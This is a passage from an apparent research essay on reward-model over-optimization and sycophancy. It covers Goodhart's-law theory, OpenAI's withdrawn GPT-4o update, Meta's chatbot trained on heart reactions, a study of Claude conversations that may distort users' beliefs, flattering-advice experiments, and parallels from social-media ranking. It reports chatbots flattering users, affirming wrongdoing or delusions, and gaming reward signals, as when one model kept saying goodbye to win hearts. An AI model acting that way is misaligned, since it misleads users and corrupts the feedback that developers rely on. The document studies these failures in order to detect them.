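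The 30% to 40% figure is uncertain. The instruction to support the user may have produced warmer and more confident prose, and the researchers did not control for tone or length, so part of the gap may reflect style. Some prompts also had no real error to correct, such as one that asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue. The figure may also differ for commercial developers, who often use much larger reward models trained on private data.

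The researchers then split the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher, and ran best-of-N with a different language model, which answered without instructions to agree or correct. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell where correction had. Because they used the same reward models to split the prompts and to select the responses, the result was partly bound to match the theory. Still, the test shows that a bias measured on artificial responses can predict how selection changes sycophancy in another model's ordinary responses. That model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning. The split does not readily explain this increase, because correction scored higher on most prompts.

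### Ranking the best responses correctly

If top scores have this much influence, a reward model's accuracy should matter most for the highest-scored responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Chasing the Tail*. They give every response a true quality between 0 and 1, spread evenly under the base policy, so a response with quality 0.9 is better than 90% of that policy's responses. The reward model may misrank responses, but its scores must also be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

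Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on β. A good reward model and a bad one move the language model equally far from the base policy, and differ only in where they take it. With β used as above, so that larger values mean stronger optimization, the average true quality after optimization is

β / (e^β − 1) × ∫ q(u) e^(βu) du, with u running from 0 to 1

where q(u) is the true quality of a response that scores u. Since e^(βu) is largest near u = 1, mistakes in q(u) cost most there.

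Zhang and colleagues compare reward models that reverse the order of the best responses with ones that reverse the order of the worst. The table applies their formula to a reward model that reverses one half of the scale and ranks the other half correctly.

| β | KL | All ranked correctly | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
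| 5 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Reversing the order of the worst half of responses has little effect, and the loss is nearly gone by β = 10. When the best half is reversed, quality rises and then falls as optimization gets stronger, because strong optimization increasingly selects responses that the reward model ranks first but that are actually of middling quality.

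They also conclude that ranking the top responses correctly is nearly sufficient. They find that a reward model that orders only the top 10% correctly approaches the best possible result at moderate KL, and one that orders the top 40% correctly is close to optimal throughout. The 10% result depends on strong optimization. If the other 90% are in reverse order, the formula gives an average quality of 0.64 at β = 10, compared with 0.90 for a perfect ranking, and the gap nearly closes only at about β = 50. With the top 40% in order, quality is 0.89 at β = 10.

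This supports spending effort on the highest-scored responses, and Zhang and colleagues build scoring rubrics for that purpose. But their theorem covers a milder kind of error than flattery. In the theorem, equally good responses always get equal scores, and a reward model that reverses the order of the top tenth still puts good responses there. A flattering review of a business that loses money on every sale could be one of the worst responses and still get one of the highest scores.

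### When a very high score is bad news

Errors like that can be modeled by treating the score as the sum of true quality and error. If the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a response that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. On average, error accounts for half of a high score, but expected quality still rises with the score. The chance that a response is worse than average falls from 24% at a score of 1 to 1.7% at a score of 3. If all errors were like this, the highest-scored responses would be a poor place to look for bad ones.

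Now suppose that 1% of responses, chosen regardless of quality, have an extra 6 points of error, perhaps because they use a style of flattery that raters strongly favor.

| Score | Expected quality without the extra error | Share of responses with the extra error | Expected quality with it in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.05% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1% | 1.47 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 17% | 1.49 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 80% | 0.09 |
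| 6 | 3.0 | 99% | 0.04 |
| 8 | 4.0 | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

Expected quality peaks at 1.6, at a score of about 3.6, and then falls sharply. Only about 1 in 90,000 ordinary responses scores above 6, because that takes an exceptional combination of quality and luck, but half of the responses with the extra 6 points do. So a response that scores 6 almost certainly has the extra error, and it is about as good as one picked at random. In this example, the top 1% of responses score above about 4.3, and a trigger set there would work extremely well because nearly nine in ten of them have the extra error.

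In this model, expected quality falls somewhere on the scale only if the extra error is more than about 2.8 points, twice the standard deviation of ordinary scores. The share of responses with the extra error affects only where the fall happens.

With an extra error of only 2 points, expected quality keeps rising with the score and is 2.4 at a score of 6. But responses with the extra error are still concentrated at the top, making up 16% of the top 1% by score, compared with 1% of all responses. High approval can therefore be a useful trigger for checking for a particular fault, even when it also indicates higher quality overall.

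### Goodhart's law and extreme errors

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that how badly the measure fails depends on how common extreme errors are. If quality and error both follow bell curves, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. If errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, that correlation can become negative.

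They also derive a rough limit on how selective one should be when errors have thick tails. A score whose correlation with quality is 0.99, far higher than any reward model is likely to reach, should not be used to select less than about the top 14% of candidates. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for very high scores. They call errors heavy-tailed when the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If such errors are independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently thinner tail, then the expected quality of responses scoring above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. An extreme score is then little evidence of quality, because it most likely comes from one enormous error. If errors are sufficiently light-tailed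 and quality has no upper bound, expected quality instead rises without limit.

A KL penalty does not prevent the heavy-tailed failure. Suppose one response in a million has a reward of 1,000 because of an error. If the model learns to give that kind of response one time in a thousand, its average reward rises by one point, while its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006. The average KL looks harmless because the model can behave exactly as before the other 999 times.

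Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, one reward model's scores roughly followed a bell curve. A direct search for high-scoring text found only wildly improbable strings with modest scores. But these tests measured total scores, and the errors within them could be distributed differently. The sample was also too small to reveal much about rare faults, since a fault in 1 response in 100,000 would have only a 15% chance of appearing in it. Light tails also don't rule out trouble at the scores that training reaches. The example with the extra 6 points has light tails, yet expected quality falls to about zero before it eventually recovers.

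The assumption that errors are independent of quality is also doubtful. A weak answer has more to gain from flattery, and a user's bad plan gives the model more to be wrong about. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption. When quality and error follow bell curves and quality varies more than error, expected quality still rises with the score, whatever the correlation between them. The paper calls this case benign because choosing the highest-scored candidates still works, even though the score becomes less informative among them.

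They also construct a case in which the largest errors go with the lowest quality, so expected quality falls towards its minimum as the score rises. For one setting of the tail, doubling the score threshold cuts expected quality to a quarter. When errors are independent, quality only returns to average. The construction proves that such a collapse is possible, but not that any real reward model behaves this way.

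Which situation applies may differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the shape of the upper end of the scores for each prompt and adjusts how strongly to favour the top-scored response. It uses "heavy tail" in a different sense, for prompts where many responses score near the maximum. The method selects more cautiously for those prompts and behaves more like best-of-N where high scores are rare. It did better than methods that were always bold or always cautious across mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests.

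### Experiments on over-optimization

Experiments showed quality rising and then falling before most of this theory existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, treated its scores as the truth, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized against a smaller model, the true score first rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N at values of N up to 60,000. For best-of-N, the change in true score closely fit a gain proportional to the square root of the KL divergence minus a loss proportional to the divergence.

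Gao and colleagues point out that independent bell-curve errors cannot explain the fall, since quality would then keep rising with the score. They attribute it mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model would keep rewarding length long after it stopped helping. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the same general explanation and lists sycophancy and wordiness among the surface features that optimization exaggerates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, also over-optimize, and that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fits them well.

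Collecting more preference data helps only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no more gain and risks over-optimization. The predicted dependence on M closely fit the results of tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and values of N up to 8,192. By this rule, going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by less than 3%.

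When Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with about a third of the labels randomly changed, the gain still grew with more data in much the same way. But these experiments could not detect the effect of a shared preference for flattery, because they use a reward model as the standard of truth, so any flattery the model scores highly counts as quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out cases where people choose a response that only appears to be what they want.

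## What happened when chatbots were trained on user approval

OpenAI and Meta have both trained chatbots on users' reactions and published some of the results. These results can show what a chatbot learns from real users, which experiments with simulated raters cannot. OpenAI withdrew its model within days, while Meta's model received more heart reactions but scored lower for helpfulness. Evidence on why this happens comes from an Anthropic study of rated conversations and from experiments in which people rated flattering advice.

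### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined many small training changes that the company had tested separately, including changes to the model's memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

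OpenAI reviewed its updates with offline evaluations, which score a model's responses to fixed sets of prompts, and with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'. Finally, experienced staff chatted with the model to see how it behaved, which the company called a "vibe check".

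Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for the *New York Times* from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

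The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone identified the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to set against good scores and positive signals from users. The company launched HH because of those signals.

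The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, including fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions included in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

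It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the update trained with and without the thumbs reward.

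The rollback suggests that the new reward was not the only cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company kept that version to preserve improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Thumbs ratings may have affected that version too, since *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, describes them as a regular part of training.

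In the vibe check, testers in effect audited an unusually popular model and found a fault that did not show up in the ratings. Their finding made no difference because OpenAI based its decision on the ratings. The testers judged the model as a whole, so the case does not show how many of its best-liked individual responses were flattering.

OpenAI then promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release checks. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

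OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained its next major model directly against sycophancy, by scoring responses for it and using the score as a reward. On fixed test prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. This method doesn't require a trigger, but it can only catch faults that a developer has thought to measure. OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025, after GPT-5 had launched.

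User preferences still influenced the product. GPT-5 used a router to decide which model answered each message, and OpenAI trained the router partly on measured correctness and how often users preferred its responses. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much weight thumbs ratings carry in its 2026 models.

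### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta ran the comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3).

The researchers trained the heart predictor on a million messages, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of training messages with hearts to 10%. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

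Each of the three new versions then answered at least a million prompts from Meta AI users.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages, approximately | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

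Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The smaller increase is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but some users presumably sent several.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a reward model's scale, where only differences between scores matter. Converting those differences into preference rates with the Bradley-Terry formula suggests a modest loss. A rater would choose the original version's response about 56% of the time at the higher weight, where the difference was 0.25, and about 52% of the time at the lower weight, where it was 0.07.

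Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, so the loss in helpfulness also does not mean that users preferred unhelpful answers. They attribute the loss to a limited optimization budget, since training a model harder for hearts leaves less room to improve it in other ways. OpenAI similarly said that the changes in its update had weakened the main reward. Auditing popular responses would not recover this part of the loss, which would occur even if every heart were deserved.

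The farewells came from users' habit of ending a conversation with a heart. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the higher weight kept saying goodbye. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at the lower weight and judged that version to show no visible reward hacking, although its use of "bye" had nearly tripled.

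But farewells explain little of the rise in hearts. If saying "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, the increase in its use from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages accounts for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Much of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Response length barely changed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may simply like a warmer chatbot. The researchers did not measure sycophancy, so users may have given some of the extra hearts for flattery and others for harmless friendliness.

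The heart predictor was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, even though users sometimes gave hearts to answers they believed were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. A high predicted heart rate is therefore little help as a trigger for finding factual errors. Auditing the top-scored responses might find errors about as often as auditing randomly chosen ones.

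Han and colleagues' predictor sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely give them hearts. The researchers used a lightweight safety classifier to filter out examples that taught this bias, but the improvement was marginal, so they left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward. This result gives little hope that a simple filter will fix preference data. It is weaker evidence against the proposed audit, because the bias came largely from good but unpopular responses, which an audit of popular responses would miss. For the farewells, the researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

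### How Claude users rated potentially harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared users' ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, with what happened in the conversations. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that neighbours and intelligence agencies are stalking them, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write a complete break-up message for the user to send unchanged.

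The researchers call this distortion "potential" because a single conversation rarely shows what the user believed or did afterwards. They separately counted cases with signs that the distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

The ratings came from more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each interaction for the three kinds of potential on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a validation set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard for such a short scale, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

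For all three kinds, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated interactions overall. The pattern held across subjects, so it is not only because people complain more about failed code than about personal advice. The share was also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But it was well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that users had made a value judgment or taken an action against their own values.

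This is some of the most direct evidence that high approval can be a warning sign, but its usefulness depends on how much higher approval is for potentially distorting conversations. As a hypothetical example, suppose 6% of all rated conversations have the potential to distort, and users give a thumbs-up to 80% of all conversations and 85% of the potentially distorting ones. Then 6.4% of the liked conversations have this potential, compared with 4.5% of the disliked ones. In that case, an audit of everything with a thumbs-up might find little more than an audit of a random sample.

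The cases of regret show that ratings can reveal harm once the user has noticed it. If someone sends a drafted message, sees it go badly and returns to complain, the developer already has a reason to distrust the response. Extra scrutiny of approved responses would be most useful when the user doesn't notice the harm, as when someone comes away believing in a conspiracy and so has no complaint to make. It could also catch cases where a user liked a drafted message, regretted sending it and never reported it.

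This study cannot show that the distorting behaviour caused the higher ratings. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. People who come to a chatbot for reassurance may rate it highly whatever it tells them. The categories also include behaviour that not everyone would call a fault. A direct answer to a moral question can count as potentially distorting, even if the user wanted a second opinion and the answer was sensible.

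Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model used in training would favour disempowering responses, meaning ones that could distort the user's beliefs, judgments or actions. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the next response could be disempowering, and kept the 360 that most often led a model to give such a response when instructed to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 ordinary responses to each, and the researchers applied best-of-N sampling using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

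As N increased, the share of disempowering responses changed little. The reward model did not strongly favour these responses, although the raw thumbs data might have suggested it would, and it did not reliably discourage them. The responses with the highest rewards were therefore about as likely to be disempowering as the rest, and on these prompts a trigger based on this reward would have done little better than random selection. The test was limited because it used artificial prompts and could not reveal a problem confined to responses rarer than about the top 3%. The AI grader was also inconsistent, and sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

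A trigger could be more useful if it also took the conversation's subject into account. In a general sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In a later Anthropic study of personal guidance, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026, 9% of conversations included sycophancy, but the share was 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Relationship support was also among the uses where the chatbots Meta trained on heart reactions gained the most hearts, so training on reactions may reward a model most in conversations where flattery is a particular risk.

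### Experiments on flattering advice

To find out whether flattery itself raises ratings, researchers have to give similar people different responses. Cheng and colleagues did this in three experiments published in *Science*. They first checked that ordinary models flatter people by affirming their actions. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but on average the models affirmed the poster's actions 51% of the time.

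In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person in one of four such disputes and read a response that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that was either sycophantic or not. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on seven-point scales.

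| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
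| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The researchers put these increases at roughly 9% to 15% in rated quality, 6% to 9% in trust and 13% in the likelihood of returning. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received non-sycophantic advice, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice.

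A warm, human-like tone did not significantly change how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither did telling them the advice came from a person instead of an AI. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Auditors who looked only for gushing language would therefore miss responses that endorse bad behaviour in a neutral tone, and these can be just as persuasive.

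The researchers assigned people to responses at random, so the higher ratings are an effect of the responses rather than of who chose to use them. But the experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition. The researchers had found that people often read supposedly neutral responses as affirming. Some of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery. In the live chats, nobody independently established who was at fault, so some of the affirmation may have been warranted. The imagined disputes are clearer examples of missed defects, since the community had judged the user in the wrong. All the participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may respond differently.

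These effects are larger than the small preference for inappropriate agreement in existing preference datasets. This is probably because the experiments compared clear affirmation with clear criticism, and the advice was about the participants' own real or imagined conduct.

### Users' reactions and annotators' judgments

Unlike annotators, who rate the responses they are assigned, users choose whether to give feedback. The few who do may differ from the rest, and the makeup of this group can change over time. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models improve, users may have fewer basic failures to complain about, so emotional conversations could make up a larger share of those rated even if they are no more common than before. A developer could then mistake a change in who gives ratings for a change in what users like.

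Users also have a stake in the answer. The author of the houseplant plan may be disappointed to learn that every box loses money and blame the response, while an annotator comparing two reviews of the plan has no reason to mind. Users also rate responses without the instructions annotators get about what makes a response good, and a heart can mean that an answer was useful, that it was kind or that the conversation is over.

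Users usually react to one response without seeing an alternative, but this seems to matter less. Han and colleagues took pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, kept one from each pair and labelled it liked or disliked. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the full pairs. But the labels still came from annotators, so the test does not show that users' reactions are equally informative.

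There is still a good case for using user reactions. Han and colleagues argue that annotators apply rules written by researchers, whose goals may differ from those of users. A user may also know whether advice worked or whether a joke suited the friend it was for, which an annotator usually cannot know. Reactions also come in large numbers from real conversations, including kinds of requests no researcher would have thought to test.

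User ratings are also correlated with whether people keep using the product. Among new Meta AI users, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up ratings and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down ratings. These are only correlations, and people can return to a product that does them no good, which is a known problem with systems that optimize for clicks and watch time.

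In the GPT-4o case, users also helped expose the fault. Users in the A/B test had liked HH, but within days of the launch others were describing in detail what was wrong with it, which a thumbs rating does not allow. Both OpenAI and Han and colleagues have proposed using longer-term signals, which might capture some of this. But it is hard to link a user's return a week later to any one response. Return rates may not reveal flattery either, since users of HH were also more likely to come back the next day.

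## What recommender systems show about optimizing for engagement

Recommender systems choose the posts and videos people see on services such as Facebook and TikTok, and they were trained on users' reactions long before chatbots were. Most rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. The companies that run them found that people often engaged with posts they later said they disliked. The companies sometimes responded by checking very engaging posts or showing them to fewer people, but they rarely acted on high engagement alone, and they published few results.

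### Why more engagement can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive side, which reacts only to the current post, and a reflective side, which weighs whether the visit is worth the time. The model treats the reflective side's judgment as what the user really wants.

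The user views posts one at a time. After each post, the user still wants to see more with probability q. While that interest lasts, a post is worth v on average, and viewing it takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. Once the interest ends, further posts are worth nothing. But with probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one even if they would rather leave. On average,

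net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

posts viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The q terms cover posts the user wants to see, and the p terms cover extra posts viewed on impulse. The table shows what happens as p rises when v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| p | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

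In the last row, the user expects a visit to do more harm than good and stays away. A platform that adjusted p to maximize viewing would therefore settle on a value that gives the user no benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds for any starting values at which the user would visit. This result could explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

The platform can't detect the problem from session length alone. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.93, the user also views 14 posts, but the net benefit is 7 instead of 1. Impulsive appeal isn't always bad, because posts that are hard to stop viewing may also be more enjoyable. If v = 1.5 + 0.5p, the net benefit rises from 5 to 6.5 as the user goes from viewing 10 posts to about 11, then falls to zero at about 19.5 posts. Experiments on reward models found a similar rise and fall.

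The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy, so the harm comes from treating behaviour as a sign of what people want, not from a profit motive. But this problem is milder than a missed defect, because the guest knows on reflection that they ate too many chips, and the host could ask them. Someone who believes a flattering review of their business plan would probably still approve of the review on reflection.

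### Twitter's ranking compared with what users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter (now X) was showing people what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as in Twitter's alternative chronological feed.

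Participants rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the tweet was, whether it was hostile to a political group, and how it made them feel about each side. The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

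| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political group | | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, people slightly preferred what the engagement ranking chose, so predicted engagement was a weak sign of value, but people tended to value political tweets slightly less when their predicted engagement was higher. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, and a company looking only at that result would have missed this difference between political tweets and tweets overall. In preference data, too, approval is a less reliable sign of quality for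 some subjects than for others.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. For each person, they scored roughly 20 tweets by the person's answers (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and kept the top ten. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the engagement feed did, but about as much towards the other side. Asking people for a considered judgment removed posts that annoyed them but kept unfair ones they liked, which is also a risk when raters judge a chatbot's answers.

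When the researchers broke ties between tweets that readers wanted equally by favouring those without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and leaned no further towards the reader's own side. In effect, they used approval to narrow the options and a separate check to choose among them.

Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to re-rank, about half of them selected for engagement. Their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. They cite experiments that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on political polarization.

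### Demoting posts that people engaged with

In 2014, Facebook began showing some popular links less because they were clickbait, meaning their headlines urged people to click without telling them what they would find. These links got many clicks, so the ranking had shown them to more people. But in a Facebook survey, people preferred more informative headlines 80% of the time. El-Arini and Tang (2014) announced in *News Feed FYI* that Facebook would start to consider what happened after the click. The ranking would show a link less if people came straight back to Facebook, or if many clicked but few liked, shared or commented on it.

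A high click rate counted against a link only when a later signal contradicted it. Nobody reviewed the articles, and Facebook said only that a small set of publishers might lose some of their audience. The rule could also flag links wrongly. Digiday pointed out that it might hurt publishers who deliver news efficiently, since readers can get what they need from a short article in seconds. Two years later, Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook was introducing a very similar change, so the first one had evidently not solved the problem.

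In November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engaged more on average with posts that came closer to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they said afterwards that they disliked them (note reproduced in Dutch Ministry of Health, 2020). Revealing photos near the limit on nudity got more engagement, as did offensive posts that fell just short of hate speech. According to the transcript of a press call that day (Facebook, 2018), this seemed to happen wherever the company drew the line. A stricter rule would therefore just move the most engaging posts to the new line.

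Facebook responded by training AI systems to recognize borderline posts and show them to fewer people the closer they came to the line. Zuckerberg hoped this would remove the incentive to make such posts. The AI system judged posts by their content, so a popular post far from the line kept its audience. A borderline post lost reach without anyone reviewing it again, which made this a standing penalty rather than an audit. Zuckerberg gave no figures for how much engagement rose near the line or how well the demotion worked. Facebook still demotes such posts, but Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, updated in July 2025, describes making them less visible to people who prefer not to see them.

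In 2020 Facebook ran experiments that asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with many viewers were more likely to be rated bad. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the experiments for the *New York Times*, partly from an internal summary. This is the closest parallel in social media to the claim that defects are more common among the best-liked responses. It supports that claim only loosely, because the article does not say how large the difference was, and many people can see a post without liking it.

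The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted them. People saw fewer objectionable posts, but they opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce how often or how long they used Facebook. The company approved this second version. A spokesman told the *Times* that Facebook never made such changes solely because of their effect on time spent. But the team wrote in its summary that the drop in visits "motivated us to try a different approach".

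Facebook's experience also suggests a risk in using triggers that outsiders can set off. The company had built a detector for "hate bait", posts that break no rules but attract many hateful comments. It used the detector for groups but not for pages, the public profiles of publishers and other organizations. People familiar with the decision said the policy team worried about the effect on right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, denied that and said the reason was that people could hurt a page they disliked by filling it with toxic comments.

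### Reviewing posts that spread quickly

The closest precedent for the proposal is a review triggered by a post spreading fast. In August 2020, the Center for American Progress's *Fighting Coronavirus Misinformation and Disinformation* recommended "virality circuit breakers", named after the rules that pause trading on stock exchanges. When a post about the coronavirus was trending and showed reliable signs of misinformation, a platform would stop promoting it and have fact-checkers review it quickly, but leave it up during the review. Like Facebook's clickbait rule, the trigger combined popularity with another warning sign.

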